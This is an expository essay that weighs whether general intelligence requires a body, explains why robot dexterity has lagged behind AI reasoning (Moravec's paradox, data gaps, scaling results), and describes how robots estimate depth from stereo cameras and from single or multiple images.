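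This middle position means that some disagreements are partly about what counts as embodiment. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) propose that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. This conflicts with Ma and Narayanan's view partly because the two groups define embodiment differently. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on an environment, whereas Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world. If an agent became generally intelligent inside a physics simulator, each side could therefore cite it as support. They would still disagree about the money-making agent on the internet, which senses and acts but has no shape and obeys no physics, because Fellous and colleagues expect an embodied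 agent to have both a shape and physical limits.

Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. They also point to the continuity between the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of humans. This is weak evidence that intelligence requires a body, because every known intelligent creature also has cells, a metabolism and ancestors, which by the same reasoning would be necessary too. Ma and Narayanan instead suggest that animals became intelligent because survival is a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that other goals could be equally demanding.

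Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. Without a test to distinguish the two, no counterexample could refute the claim that general intelligence requires a body, because a defender could call any disembodied system's intelligence simulated, whatever it achieved.

Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for an enactive approach to AI, which they say requires more than a simulated body. Enactive theories treat perception and action as parts of a single activity, in which a creature perceives by exploring. The body affects what there is to perceive. For example, a cup looks graspable only to something that can grasp. Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example about traffic lights. A system that has watched enough of them can predict that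 yellow follows green and red follows yellow. When a light breaks, the system has no other knowledge to use, whereas an agent that learned by intervening could look for the fault or stop the traffic.

The traffic-light example is persuasive about the value of intervening, but it gives little reason to insist on a body, because an agent can intervene in software too. Someone who changes a program one line at a time to learn why it crashes is exploring causes the same way.

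Another part of the enactive case does concern bodies. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so they can succeed or fail by their own standards. Designers choose the rewards of a reinforcement learning system, and Rafiee and Sutton say that no artificial system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation. If general intelligence required such standards, most robots would fail along with language models, because a household robot has no more at stake in folding a towel than a chatbot has in writing an essay. The argument would then be about life or self-maintenance, and having a body would meet only part of the requirement.

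Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that their ideas need more precise definitions. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its skills, and whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied. If such an agent could, the premise that grounding needs a body would exclude almost none of the AI agents in use in 2026.

Bakshi, a New Delhi attorney who reviewed the requirements for general intelligence in July 2026, distinguishes a strong claim from a moderate one. The strong claim is that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, which Bakshi concludes "goes beyond the available evidence". The moderate claim is that bodily experience provides some cognitive structures that training on language cannot. Bakshi ran no new experiments and relied on other people's research to judge the strong claim. That judgment is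 also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where Bakshi lists embodiment among 23 constraints and says that a property belongs on the list only if any general intelligence would need it.

Bakshi also points out that a child handles cups before learning the word, whereas many robot models learn about cups from text and captioned pictures and only later practise with an arm. Experiments are needed to test whether this order matters and whether the moderate claim is true. People and animals that have lacked a sense or the ability to move provide some evidence about both.

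### Evidence from animals and people

In the classic experiment on movement, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens (*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, 1963). Most of the kittens lived in darkness until one of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. The pairs then spent three hours a day in a striped cylinder. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so that both saw much the same things. After roughly 30 hours, the kittens that had walked reached out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens in the gondola did neither reliably, but they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

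Both groups of kittens in Held and Hein's experiment had bodies and working eyes, but only the active kittens' own steps changed what they saw. The result fits O'Regan and Noë's theory that seeing involves learning how sensations change with action. Alternatively, the passive kittens may have seen well enough but learned to ignore sights that never depended on what they did. In either case, they lacked the ability to guide movement by sight, and Held and Hein did not measure anything like reasoning.

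Children who gain their sight late provide evidence about how one sense connects to another. O'Regan and Noë recount older cases, such as a patient who was surprised that a round coin changed shape when it turned, and an eighteenth-century boy who could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) ran a proper test with five children and teenagers in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery for blindness from birth. Each participant examined a toy-like block and then chose it from a pair.

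Participants were right 98% of the time when they both examined the block and chose it by touch, and 92% of the time when they did both by sight. When they felt the block and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three whom the researchers tested again improved greatly, in one case within a week. Without any visual experience, knowing a shape by touch evidently does not let a person recognize it by sight, but a few days of that experience may be enough. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to add senses to a system late, although these children had spent years handling objects.

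Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, offers a long-term test of whether thinking depends on movement. Many children with the disease never walk. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy*, compared 96 young people with the disease with 45 of their healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The average IQ was 109.6 among the patients, 107.3 among the siblings and 104.1 among the other children. The patients had forms of the disease ranging from severe to mild, so some of them had moved around a good deal.

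In *Matching pairs difficulty in children with spinal muscular atrophy type I*, however, Polido and colleagues (2017) used an eye tracker to test twelve children with the most severe form, and found them slower and less accurate than healthy children at matching pictures and symbols. The cause may be lack of movement, illness, time on a ventilator or less teaching. Because children with the disease can still see, hear and feel, and can usually move their eyes, their test results are evidence about how much movement a developing mind needs, but don't show whether a mind could develop without a body.

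Some theories hold that people recognise an action by simulating it with their own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with severely shortened or missing arms. These participants could not have learned to perform ordinary hand actions, yet they recognised, predicted and remembered such actions about as well as people with typical limbs. This counts against the idea that one must be able to do something to recognise it. But the evidence concerns movement of only one part of the body. The participants could move the rest of their bodies, and they had spent their lives watching other people's hands.

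Colour is a purer case, because nobody can touch or hear it. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that people born blind can learn more about colour than arbitrary associations, which the philosopher John Locke thought were all they could learn. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. Both groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

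Blind people presumably learned most of this from conversation and reading, so language can convey an understanding of colour as well as facts about it. This is the strongest human evidence against the moderate claim, though it concerns only one sense. A follower of Harnad could reply that, as in the zebra example, blind people can build an understanding of colour from their many concepts grounded in touch and hearing.

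Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller realised that Sullivan's finger movements were names for things. She later graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote several books. Her life shows that a person can develop a rich intellect without sight or hearing after infancy, but it does not show that touch is dispensable. If anything, the scene at the pump illustrates Harnad's theory well, since the symbol acquired its meaning when Keller felt the water.

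All of these people had bodies. A mind can develop without sight, without hearing or without walking, but that doesn't imply that it can develop without all three at once. Similarly, a person can live without either kidney but not without both. Language models trained only on text come closest to a case where all three are missing.

### What language models know about the senses

A text-only model has no senses or limbs, but it learns from text written by people who have both. Researchers can therefore measure how much sensory knowledge a model can learn from text. In experiments that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use to display them, then asked for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that its colour words stood in roughly the same relations to one another as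 the colours themselves. GPT-3 could also learn words such as "left" and "north" from a few examples in a grid of text characters, then apply them to rotated grids. Liétard and colleagues found that language models encoded the locations of cities and countries better than chance, and that larger models did this better than smaller ones.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT models' ratings of how similar two items were with people's ratings. The models worked from descriptions of musical pitches, loudness, colours, tastes, consonants and the tones of instruments. Their ratings correlated with human ratings in every domain. From the models' ratings, the researchers reconstructed the colour wheel and the spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which had also learned from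 images, showed no consistent advantage on the visual task.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a concept is. Others measured how much people experience it through senses such as sight and smell, or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings matched people's well on the scales unrelated to the senses or action, less well on the sensory scales and worst on the action scales. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on the scales related to vision.

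The moderate claim predicts this ordering, but it could also arise because people seldom write down what they already know from using their hands. More detailed descriptions of bodily experience should close the gap if the cause is missing text, but not if it is missing experience. The models in these studies were also several generations old by late 2026. Since leading models now train on images as well as text, newer results would be weaker evidence of what text alone can teach.

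Even if the gap persists, it matters for general intelligence only if other thinking depends on the missing knowledge. Lakoff and Johnson's theory implies that it might, since they trace abstract concepts to bodily ones. If they are right, a system with a poor grasp of action should also be poor at abstract reasoning. Yet models have become excellent at mathematics while still struggling with physical tasks. A defender of the theory could answer that human bodies shaped these abstract concepts long ago, and that models learn them from their training text. That may be true, but it supports only the much weaker claim that general intelligence depends on somebody having had a body, even if the system itself has none.

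## Why physical skill has lagged behind reasoning

An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably make a bed would be an example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. One explanation is that physical skill evolved over a far longer period than reasoning. Another is that machines have had far more examples of reasoning to learn from than of physical skill. If the second explanation is right, robots' physical skills should catch up as companies record more physical work.

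### The explanation from evolution

Moravec preferred the first explanation. He thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving so well that they work unconsciously, so people mistake them for simple skills. Reasoning feels hard because humans are new to it, but Moravec doubted that it was very difficult in itself.

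In 1988, engineers wrote most programs by hand, which was very hard to do for skills that people perform without knowing how. A programmer can write down the rules of chess, but nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face or how tightly to grip a wet glass. A system that learns from examples doesn't need written rules, so this problem mattered less once machine learning took over. But such a system does need enough examples.

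The other part of Moravec's explanation, that older skills are harder to build, does not fit well with the order in which robots have progressed. Animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are only tens of millions of years old. Walking should therefore be harder for robots than handling objects, but it has been easier. The roboticist Ken Goldberg writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that training in simulation works well for walking and even backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Epoch AI found that robots already deliver food and inspect remote sites commercially, but that most industrial and household tasks are not yet done by commercial robots. Walking isn't completely solved, since many humanoids still struggled with stairs late in 2025, according to Fortune.

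Face recognition is another old and unconscious skill, and phones now do it routinely. A defender of Moravec could reply that a skill's difficulty depends on how much of the brain it uses, rather than on its age. The hand takes up a large share of the brain's motor cortex, while walking relies heavily on circuits in the spinal cord. This would explain why handling objects is harder than walking, but not why machine vision has succeeded, because vision also takes up a large share of the brain.

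### Whether anyone has measured the pattern

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and look for a negative correlation. Narayanan thinks researchers see one because they ignore two large groups of tasks. The first group is easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, so it interests nobody. The second is hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, and few serious researchers work on it.

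Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Across all 100, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss only the 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the correlation among those tasks is perfectly negative.

The objection refutes the paradox as a general law about tasks, but not the narrower observation that machines still lack many physical skills that almost every adult has. A lack of interest can't explain that gap. Brooks notes that Heinrich Ernst already found robot manipulation very hard in 1961, and researchers have worked on it ever since.

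Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec praised solved closed problems, such as how to stack blocks, and failed outside them. In early 2026, Narayanan considered reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research still unsolved. The Riemann proof makes that view harder to defend for mathematics. But it fits his suggestion that AI improves fastest where its answers can be verified, since a computer can check a proof, while no program can immediately tell whether a legal argument is good.

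Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite as an illustration of the paradox. They stopped after 2012 and 2013, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s. In 2011, the paradox would have led a forecaster to expect vision to stay hard, and it could be just as misleading about dexterity now.

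### The explanation from data

People had written and stored an enormous amount of text before anyone thought of training a language model on it. Each passage also supplies its own answers, because a model's guess at the next word can be checked against the word that follows. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that robots have no equivalent stock of good public data. Producing an example by remote control takes a robot and a person to operate it. The operator often can't feel what the robot touches, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

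Text from the web was both plentiful and varied. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, points out that almost every new web page contained something novel, even if only a new kind of typing error. A factory arm that welds the same joint all day produces many hours of nearly identical data.

A model can also practise mathematics and code quickly. A proof-checker or a set of software tests can mark an attempt in seconds, and thousands of copies can run at once. A robot that needs a minute per attempt gets at most 1,440 attempts a day. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* describes how a robot's failures become more informative but harder to find as it improves. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once in 1,000 attempts, which at a minute each is almost 17 hours of work.

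Simulation avoids these costs only when it is accurate. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A 2026 test called GAUGE compared three physics simulators with measurements of real objects across 14 families of tasks, and no simulator was accurate on all of them. The largest errors, according to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* (2026), involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape, which are all common in housework.

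The availability of data therefore explains the order of progress better than evolution does. The web was full of photographs of faces, engineers could simulate walking, and mathematics had a written record and could be checked automatically. Handling objects had none of these advantages. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026, but the founders of the warehouse-robot company Dexory still blamed a lack of data for physical AI's slow progress (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

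### The size of the data gap

Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset combining video with a robot's motor commands amounted to about one year.

Text alone is enough to check the first figure. According to Potter, the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 20,000 tokens an hour. At that speed, 20 trillion tokens would take a billion hours to read, or about 114,000 years without sleep. GPT-3, the 2020 model that made the benefits of large datasets obvious, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take 15 million hours to read.

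Robot datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg's estimate. The table compares several of them with those billion hours of reading. The figures for π0 and Nvidia's GR00T 1.7 come from 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), and the rest are from Goldberg and the start-ups Generalist and Dyna Robotics.

| Dataset or model | Source of the data | Hours | Hours of reading per hour of data |
|---|---|---|---|
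| Largest in Goldberg's estimate | Robots | About 8,800 | 114,000 |
| π0 | Robots | Over 10,000 | Under 100,000 |
| GR00T 1.7 | Robots, people and simulation | About 40,000 | 25,000 |
| GEN-0 | People wearing recording devices | 270,000 | 3,700 |
| GEN-1 | People wearing recording devices | Over 500,000 | Under 2,000 |
| DYNA-2 | First-person video of people | Over 1,000,000 | Under 1,000 |

By this count, the gap shrank from about 100,000-fold to 1,000-fold in roughly a year, mostly because companies began recording people instead of robots. Goldberg's estimate covered only data that includes a robot's motor commands, which first-person video of people lacks. As O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, the video also lacks the forces at the joints, the sense of touch and the physical limits of any particular robot hand. Nvidia has recorded a million hours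 of such video and tracks the position of the head and hands, which makes it easier to translate human movements into robot movements. It released 100,000 hours of the video in November 2026.

Estimates also depend on how varied the data must be. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data from working robots by 2025, far more than the one year in his comparison, but all of it came from sorting packages. 量子位 cites an estimate that the world had only about 500,000 hours of high-quality data in 2026. Generalist alone claimed that much in April, so the estimate must use a stricter standard of quality or leave out private collections.

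An hour of reading also isn't equivalent to an hour of folding towels. A robot with 14 joints that records the position of each one 50 times a second produces about 2.5 million numbers an hour. A million hours would yield 2.5 trillion numbers, which would shrink the thousandfold gap with the 20 trillion tokens to eightfold. This comparison overstates how much useful data the robot collects, because most of those numbers barely differ from the ones recorded a fiftieth of a second earlier. The gap is certainly large, but the thousandfold figure is a poor measure of how much more data robots need.

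### Comparison with a young child

In 2024, Yann LeCun compared the data a child receives through the eyes with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bytes a second, the child has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, about 50 times less. LeCun concluded that text alone could never lead to human-level AI.

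The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the child's advantage falls to about fivefold. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn from a signal. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives roughly as many bytes as one who watches a cook, and video takes up far less space once software removes the repetition between frames. *Egocentric-100K*, a dataset of people doing manual work, contains 100,405 hours of video, six times the child's waking life, but takes up only about 25 terabytes, a fortieth of LeCun's total for the child.

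A count of visual bytes also leaves out touch, the child's movements and what the child chooses to look at. Children born blind receive almost no useful data through the optic nerve, yet they learn to think and to use their hands.

The more revealing comparison, in hours, counts against the data explanation. DYNA-2 trained on over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but the child can pick up almost any toy in an unfamiliar room. Children may learn more from each hour because they can touch things and try out their own ideas, or they may inherit much of the skill, as Moravec's "billion years of experience" suggests. On the second view, evolution is also a source of data, and robots have to make up for far more than the missing recordings.

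### What a hundredfold increase in data would do

If missing data is the main obstacle, a hundredfold increase in data should improve handling across many tasks, including ones the robot has never practised. If inherited machinery matters more, robots should still improve, but more slowly, and remain well below human skill in unfamiliar situations. Narayanan's objection implies no particular result, since he thinks a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time. Roboticists disagree, and at a conference in May 2025 six of them formally debated whether data would solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

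The first large-scale evidence came in November 2025 from Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Generalist pretrained copies of a model on different amounts of data and then trained each on the same 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub> / D)<sup>α</sup>

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants that depend on the task. Under this power law, the error falls predictably as data increases, but how quickly it falls depends on α. A hundredfold increase in data would divide the error by 10 if α were 0.5, but only by about 1.6 if α were 0.1.

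Lower prediction error is useful only if it makes robots more successful. In blind tests, Generalist found that success rates on real robots also rose with more pretraining. *EgoScale* (2026), which used 20,854 hours of first-person human video, found a similarly regular relationship between data and error, and a strong correlation between error and performance on real robots.

One of Generalist's results supports Moravec's view. Models with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen this happen in language models only at much smaller sizes, around ten million parameters. Generalist suggests that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning. That may be right, but its models also had to process video, which could account for some of the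 difference.

Generalist announced at the time that robotics was "no longer limited by data", then almost doubled its dataset for the next model, GEN-1. In April 2026, it reported average success on a set of simple tasks of 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. The company also changed its training methods and the way the model runs for GEN-1, so the extra data may not explain all of the rise from 64% to 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence that pretraining on human movement helps. An update in August, GEN-1.5, could attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). Such a short demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp, so the model must already have had most of the skill.

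The widest test is Dyna Robotics' experiment with DYNA-2, which increased the amount of human video a thousandfold. After some further training on robot data, the average success rate on 14 tasks rose as follows, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*:

| Hours of human video | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

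Dyna Robotics presents this as the first true scaling law in robotics. Success rates rose steadily, but each step required ten times as much data, and the last step added only 8 percentage points, down from 17 for the step before. At 100 million hours, the success rate would reach 75% if the average gain of 11 points per step continued, or 69% if the latest gain of 8 points did. Before Dyna published its results, Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot made a similar estimate, that robots would need about 100 million hours of data to succeed at 70% to 80% of common tasks without special preparation, as 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026). Collecting that much data would take 192 years at the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was collecting in late 2025, though the industry as a whole collects much faster and is still accelerating.

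Average scores can hide sudden improvements on individual tasks. DYNA-2 failed every attempt to turn the key of a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded in 90% of attempts when trained on a million. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier results on that task. Dyna chose the tasks and scored the attempts itself, so other laboratories need to confirm the exact percentages. The Chinese company JD also found that performance kept rising as it increased its human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, which makes the general trend more credible.

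The evidence so far supports the data explanation, because robots reliably improve with more data, including data from human hands. But robots need far more data than children do, so Moravec's explanation may still account for how slow progress has been.

### Obstacles besides data

Steve Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) lists data as one of many obstacles. Another is that no robot hand yet matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. Robots also have to pick out objects in clutter, judge where to grasp them, plan a sequence of movements, and change the plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. They need to know where a household keeps its supplies and how a particular nursing-home resident normally walks. Strength, endurance, balance and power for the robot's electronics are further problems, though wheels make some of them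 easier.

More data could help with most of these problems, and better reasoning models could help with planning and context. Neither would make a fragile touch sensor last longer. So if companies collect a hundred times more data and robots still drop the glass, the hand may be the cause, and the failure would not show that Moravec was right. The remote-operation test would help determine whether the hand or the software is at fault, if the operator can feel what the robot touches.

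## Depth and the interpretation of three-dimensional scenes

Even a robot with an excellent hand will drop a glass if it misjudges where the glass is. An ordinary camera records the direction from which light arrives but not how far it has travelled. A robot that relies on cameras therefore has to calculate distance, estimate it from experience, or learn to act without knowing it exactly.

### Why one image does not fix distance

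A point Z metres in front of a camera and X metres to one side appears x = fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels, a measure of how much the lens magnifies. With f = 700, an object 1 m wide and 1 m away spans 700 pixels.

Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so an object twice as large and twice as far away appears the same size in the image. A toy car 10 cm long and 50 cm away spans 140 pixels, and so does a real car 4 m long and 20 m away. An unknown focal length adds further ambiguity, because a zoom lens can make a distant object look as large as a near one.

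### Depth from two cameras

A second camera removes the ambiguity. Place it a distance B to the right of the first, facing the same way. The left camera sees the point at fX/Z. From the right camera, the point is only X − B to the side, so it appears at f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one position from the other gives the shift between the images, d = fB/Z, and therefore:

Z = fB/d

With f = 700 pixels and B = 6 cm, roughly the distance between human eyes, fB is 42. A point half a metre away shifts by 84 pixels, and a point 3 m away by only 14. An error of one pixel in d changes Z by about Z²/(fB), so the depth error grows with the square of the distance.

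| Distance | Shift between images | Depth error from one pixel | Depth error from a tenth of a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 84 pixels | 6 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 1 m | 42 pixels | 24 mm | 2.4 mm |
| 3 m | 14 pixels | 21 cm | 2.1 cm |

A coin is about 2 mm thick, so with a 6 mm depth error, a gripper could close on the air above it or press into the table. The pins of a plug have to line up with the socket to within about a millimetre. Sideways errors are much smaller, since one pixel covers only 0.7 mm at half a metre. Good software can also match images to a fraction of a pixel, which makes picking up the coin and inserting the plug feasible at arm's length. Neither is feasible from across the room, but a robot can move closer and look again.

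Moving two cameras farther apart makes depth estimates more precise, but their views then overlap less and are harder to match. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *StereoPolicy*, trained robot policies on pairs of images and found that they worked best when the distance between the cameras was about 10% of the distance to the object. A separation of 6 cm suited objects 60 to 80 cm away.

The formula also assumes that the software has correctly matched the pixels that show the same point in the two images. A blank wall has no distinct features to match, while parts of a repeating pattern can each have several possible matches. Some depth cameras project a pattern of dots onto the scene to add features to plain surfaces.

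### How a network estimates depth from one photograph

People can judge distance with one eye closed because they have learned how scenes usually look. Neural networks can learn similar cues, such as perspective, shading, blur and the way near objects hide far ones. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, survey the methods, and a typical modern network works as follows:

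1. The network divides the photograph into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. This part has usually already learned from a huge collection of ordinary images.
2. Its attention layers update each patch using information from the others. A patch of bare floor can then take account of the chair standing on it.
3. A decoder combines coarse and fine features into a depth for every pixel.
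4. During training, an algorithm compares these depths with measurements from a laser scanner or depth camera, or with the exact depths in a computer-generated scene, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

A network may learn to judge depth from cues people don't expect. In 2019, van Dijk and de Croon altered images to test one network and found that it relied mainly on an object's vertical position in the picture, and less on its apparent size. Vertical position works as a cue on a flat floor, where distant objects appear higher up, but it would mislead a robot about a mug on a shelf.

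Many networks predict only relative depth. If D is a correct relative prediction, so is αD + β for any positive α and, in many models, any β. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for a cup, a box and a wall could therefore mean 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, or 1, 1.1 and 1.2 m. Relative depth is enough to blur the background of a portrait but not to reach for the cup. A metric network predicts depth in metres, so it must estimate the scale as well as the layout.

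Knowing the camera's focal length helps in estimating depth from a photograph. If an object fills the same number of pixels through a lens with twice the focal length, it is twice as far away. Some networks therefore predict depth as if one standard camera had taken every photograph, then multiply by the ratio of the actual focal length to the standard one. Others take the direction of each pixel's line of sight as an input, or estimate the focal length from the image.

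### How accurate single-image depth is

Researchers usually report two measures. If p is the predicted depth of a pixel and g the true depth, the absolute relative error, or Rel, is the average of |p − g|/g. The accuracy score δ<sub>1</sub> is the share of pixels for which the larger of p/g and g/p is below 1.25. Some papers also give the root-mean-square error in metres, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

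These standards are loose for a robot. For a cup 50 cm away, δ<sub>1</sub> counts any estimate between 40 and 62.5 cm as correct, so a robot could rely on a network that scores 100% and still never grasp the cup.

Even by this standard, estimates of metric depth from a single image remain unreliable. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images from seven datasets of everyday scenes. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels met the δ<sub>1</sub> standard. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for some of the models.

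| Model | Given the camera's details? | δ<sub>1</sub> | Rel | Failed images | Still failed after scale correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.131 | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| MoGe-2 | Yes | 0.877 | 0.136 | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| Depth Anything 3, metric version | Yes | 0.865 | 0.128 | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| MetricAnything-PointMap | No | 0.857 | 0.138 | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| MoGe-2 | No | 0.769 | 0.157 | 20.5% | 0.1% |
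| Depth Pro | No | 0.543 | 0.276 | 44.0% | 0.4% |

For the last column, Jiang and colleagues multiplied all the depths in each image by the single number that best matched them to the true depths. Almost all the failures disappeared, so these models usually get the shape of a scene right but its size wrong. In principle, one known length in the picture would be enough to correct the size, and a robot that can see its own gripper could use the gripper's length.

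The share of images on which most of the 11 models failed was 28% in HAMMER, which shows tabletops, but only 0.3% in NYUv2, which shows rooms, and zero in KITTI, which shows street scenes. Many of the HAMMER images where most models failed showed empty tables, and adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. Success on street scenes is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot will judge distances on a tabletop, where many robots work.

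### Recovering a scene from several views

A robot can usually take more than one picture. Traditional software finds the same points in many photographs, then solves for the camera positions and 3D points that best fit all the photographs. In good conditions this is still the most precise method, but it is slow and works poorly when few points match or when things move.

A network called DUSt3R replaced much of this procedure. It takes two photographs and directly predicts a 3D position for every pixel, in one shared set of coordinates. Its successor, VGGT, handles many photographs at once. The Depth Anything models at first predicted relative depth from single images, but *Depth Anything 3* (2025) accepts any number of views.

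*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of VGGT, from the University of Oxford and Meta. The network divides each photograph into patches and adds 17 tokens, one for the camera and 16 for the scene as a whole. Some layers relate the patches within one photograph, and others exchange information between photographs. The output is a depth map for each photograph and nine numbers for each camera: four for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view. With these, simple geometry can place every pixel in a single 3D scene.

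The table gives δ<sub>1</sub> followed by Rel. Each model received ten frames per scene, so the scores aren't comparable with those for single photographs.

| Dataset | VGGT | Depth Anything 3 | VGGT-Ω, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH3D, still scenes | 97.4%, 0.036 | 99.6%, 0.015 | 99.8%, 0.009 |
| 7 Scenes, still rooms | 91.9%, 0.073 | 93.0%, 0.063 | 96.3%, 0.050 |
| TUM-Dynamic, moving scenes | 92.2%, 0.064 | 94.3%, 0.049 | 98.3%, 0.035 |
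| Sintel, animated film | 79.2%, 0.189 | 86.1%, 0.118 | 93.5%, 0.081 |

More data helped here too. When Wang and colleagues increased the training set from about two thousand sequences to two million, the average error in the position of 3D points fell from 0.275 to 0.073. They could also train on 18 million videos without any depth measurements.

Several views of a scene don't determine its scale by themselves. A doll's house filmed from positions a few centimetres apart can look exactly like a real house filmed from positions metres apart. *VG3R* (2026), which builds its reconstruction network on a video generator, therefore recovers depth only up to an unknown overall scale. A robot can find the scale by measuring how far its arm has moved the camera.

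### From geometry to objects

Even a perfect depth map doesn't show which pixels belong to which object, and depth is only a partial guide to separating them. Two stacked books may have almost no gap between them, while the table may be visible through the handle of a single mug. Several recent systems, such as SegVGGT, therefore learn to reconstruct a scene and separate its objects jointly, according to *VGGT-∀* (2026).

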